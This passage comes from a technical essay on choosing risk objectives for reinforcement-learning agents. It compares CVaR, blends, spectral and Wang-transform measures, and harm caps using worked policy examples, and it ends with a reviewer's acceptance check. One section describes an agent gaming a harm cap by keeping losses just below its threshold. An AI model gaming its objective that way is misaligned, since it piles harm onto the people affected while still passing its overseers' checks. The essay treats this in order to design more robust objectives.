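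A measure that puts strictly positive weight on every quantile scores B higher than A, because B's quantiles are 10 units higher for u between 0.38 and 0.93 and equal to A's everywhere else. The difference in score is 10 times the total weight on that range. This weight is zero for CVaR at α = 5%, so A and B score the same. It is 0.275 for the blend with w = 0.5, so B scores 2.75 more than A. The same reasoning applies to any change that raises some quantiles and lowers none.

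Positive weights can still be too small to matter. Dowd, Cotter and Sorwar (2008), in *Spectral Risk Measures*, examine an exponential weight function,

φ(u) = k × e^(−k(1−u)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

where a larger k moves weight towards the worst outcomes. At k = 25, one of the values they use as an illustration, A scores 43.7 and C scores 44.0. At k = 100, another of their values, A scores 87.8 and C scores 86.5, so the agent chooses C although every outcome has a positive weight. B's score at k = 100 is less than 0.01 above A's. Formally that breaks the tie, but noise would hide the difference in almost any simulation.

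Dowd and colleagues also want the weights to keep rising as losses get worse. Neither CVaR nor the blend meets this condition. The blend's weight function has only two values, so the blend is risk-neutral inside the tail. A designer who especially fears the very worst outcome needs weights that rise there.

To estimate a spectral measure from N simulated runs, an analyst sorts the losses from smallest to largest, multiplies the i-th loss by φ(i/N), adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights. Acerbi proves that this estimate is coherent for any N and that it converges to the true value if the weights are bounded. Dowd and Cotter (2007) found in *Exponential Spectral Risk Measures* that, with 10,001 simulated normal losses, 90% of estimates fell within about 2% of the average at k = 5 and about 3% at k = 100. Normal losses are a favourable case because they include no rare disasters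 far larger than the other losses. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) applies spectral measures to distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the whole distribution of its returns.

### A dispute about power weights

Dowd and colleagues found stranger behaviour with another set of weights, φ(u) = γ(1−u)^(γ−1), for γ between 0 and 1. They took γ from a standard economic formula for how people value money, in which a higher γ means more aversion to risk. In the risk measure, a higher γ means less aversion to risk, and the measure becomes the expected loss as γ approaches 1. They also report that as γ increases from near zero, the measure rises from zero to a peak and then falls.

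Wächter and Mazzoni (2010), in *Consistent Modeling of Risk Averse Behavior with Spectral Risk Measures*, reply that Dowd and colleagues matched weights to the economic formula incorrectly, and that spectral measures themselves are sound. They find no peak in their calculations. For losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, they derive an exact value of 1/(1+γ), which is 0.91 at γ = 0.1. Dowd and colleagues' table lists 0.514 for the same γ.

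The peak is probably a numerical error. Dowd and colleagues divided the distribution into 10,000 slices, but at γ = 0.1 the worst slice carries about 40% of the weight. *Spectral Risk Measures and the Choice of Risk Aversion Function* (Dowd and Cotter, 2007), an earlier draft, used ten million slices and gave 1.93 for normal losses, compared with 1.06 in the later paper. The true value is about 3.3, so even ten million slices were far too few. A designer who applied weights this steep to a few thousand simulated runs would get a badly misleading figure, almost certainly one that made the policy look safer than it is.

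Wächter and Mazzoni's reply leaves one complaint unresolved, that designers have little guidance on which weights to choose. They suggest measuring risk aversion by how quickly the weight grows, in proportion to its current size, as outcomes get worse. For exponential weights this rate is always k. This makes k easier to interpret but doesn't determine its value, and Acerbi sees no natural choice on financial grounds either.

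### A separate cap on moderate harm

Another option is to keep the tail objective and limit moderate harms directly, for example by requiring that at most 10% of outcomes have a loss of 10 or more. A passes at 7%, while B and C fail at 62% and 61.9%. People without statistical training can understand such a rule, and an auditor can check compliance using a log of incidents.

The table shows how five of the policies score on CVaR and on each repair. On every measure, lower is better.

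| Measure | A | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at α = 5% | 46 | 46 | 44.2 | 45.4 | 44.2 |
| Blend with w = 0.5 | 24.3 | 27.0 | 26.1 | 28.1 | 23.5 |
| Wang transform at 95% | 36.4 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 40.1 | 36.6 |
| Exponential weights, k = 25 | 43.7 | 45.4 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 43.4 |
| Share of outcomes with a loss of 10 or more | 7% | 62% | 61.9% | 2% | 10.9% |

Policy D shows how an agent can game the cap. It causes a loss of 9 in 98% of periods, just below the threshold, so only its disasters count towards the cap. Since its CVaR is also lower than A's, an agent that minimises CVaR under this cap chooses D over A. D ranks well behind A under the other three repairs.

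A limit based on the size of losses is harder to game. The designer can limit the average loss, counting any loss above 10 as 10. This average is 0.7 for A, 1.09 for F, 6.19 for C and 9.02 for D, so a limit of 1.1 allows A and F but rules out C and D. Reducing a harm from 10 to 9 lowers its contribution to the average by only a tenth.

Both kinds of cap leave the agent indifferent to moderate harm until it reaches the limit. A policy with disasters in 1.999% of periods and moderate harms in 8% passes the 10% cap and has a slightly lower CVaR than A, so the agent prefers it, although it causes 3,000 extra moderate harms for each disaster avoided. The cap limits total moderate harm, but not how much of it the agent will accept to avoid one disaster. The 10% cap also rejects F, which many people might accept.

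### Where the value judgment goes

Each repair replaces a judgment hidden in α with one in a new parameter. Accepting F and refusing C narrows each parameter to a range:

| Repair | Parameter | Values that accept F and refuse C |
|---|---|---|
| Blend at α = 5% | w | 0.14 to 0.75 |
| Wang transform | Confidence level | about 98% to 99.94% |
| Exponential weights | k | about 21.4 to 27.6 |
| Cap on losses of 10 or more, with CVaR at α = 5% | Permitted share | 10.9% to 61.9% |

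A conventional value can easily fall outside these ranges. The Wang transform at 95% rules out F because F scores 36.6 and A scores 36.4. Exponential weights rule out F at k = 20 and allow C at k = 30, and neither result can be guessed from the value of k.

The blend is probably the best starting point for most designers. Its formula converts w into the number of moderate harms the agent will accept for each disaster avoided, and people can debate that number without knowing what a quantile is. If some outcomes are irreversible, the designer can add a separate limit on their probability. Adding a cap is useful when the people affected have been promised that a harm will stay below a certain frequency, but a cap works poorly alone.

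### An acceptance check

A reviewer who receives a trained agent and its CVaR can't tell what the agent did to ordinary outcomes. The first thing to ask for is a comparison with a risk-neutral baseline, meaning an agent that minimises expected loss in the same environment with the same training budget. If the agent under review chose C and the baseline chose A, the comparison would look like this:

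| | Agent under review | Risk-neutral baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| Periods with a moderate harm | 60% | 5% |
| Periods with a disaster | 1.9% | 2% |
| CVaR at α = 5% | 44.2 | 46 |

The agent looks about 4% safer than the baseline on the last row alone, but the other rows show what got worse in exchange. The reviewer should list each kind of moderate harm separately, because a large increase in one can be hard to see in a total. Adding a simple hand-written policy to the comparison also helps, in case the baseline trained badly.

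Next, the reviewer tests whether the objective responds to added moderate harms. They change some harmless periods in the agent's simulated losses into periods with a moderate harm, then recalculate the score. Dividing the change in the score by the change in expected loss shows how much of the added harm the objective counts. The table gives this ratio for two increases in the share of periods with a moderate harm, from 5% to 60% (A to B) and from 60% to 70%.

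| Objective | From 5% to 60% | From 60% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at α = 5% | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at α = 10% | 0.55 | 0 |
| Blend with w = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wang transform at 95% | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Exponential weights, k = 25 | 0.32 | almost 0 |

Only the blend responds equally to both increases. The others respond less, or not at all, once the harm is common, so the test has to include frequencies well above the current frequency.

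The reviewer should add the harm only to periods that are otherwise harmless. CVaR does count harm added to periods with a disaster, so including those periods would make it look more responsive to common harms than it is. If the objective includes a cap, the reviewer should also test harms just below the cap's threshold.

Recalculating scores tests the objective but not the agent. To test the agent, the developer can retrain it in an environment that includes an option like C, which causes many more moderate harms and slightly fewer disasters. If the agent chooses that option, the reviewer can compare the resulting exchange rate between moderate harms and disasters with the one people approved.

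The reviewer should then repeat these steps for several values of α and several units of outcome. For example, CVaR ranks C ahead of A at α = 5%, but the ranking reverses at α = 10% or when the unit is half a period or two periods. A ranking this fragile is a reason to reject the objective, unless someone can explain why that level and unit are right. The blend with w = 0.5 ranks A ahead of C at every α, and at α = 5% it does so for every unit from a single action to 100 independent periods.

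It is best to agree on the lowest acceptable ratio and the highest acceptable exchange rate before the test, because a developer who has seen the results can usually find a reason to accept them. The check also covers only harms recorded as losses. If the robot's log has no entry for a blocked pavement, none of these objectives will count it, whatever the value of w.
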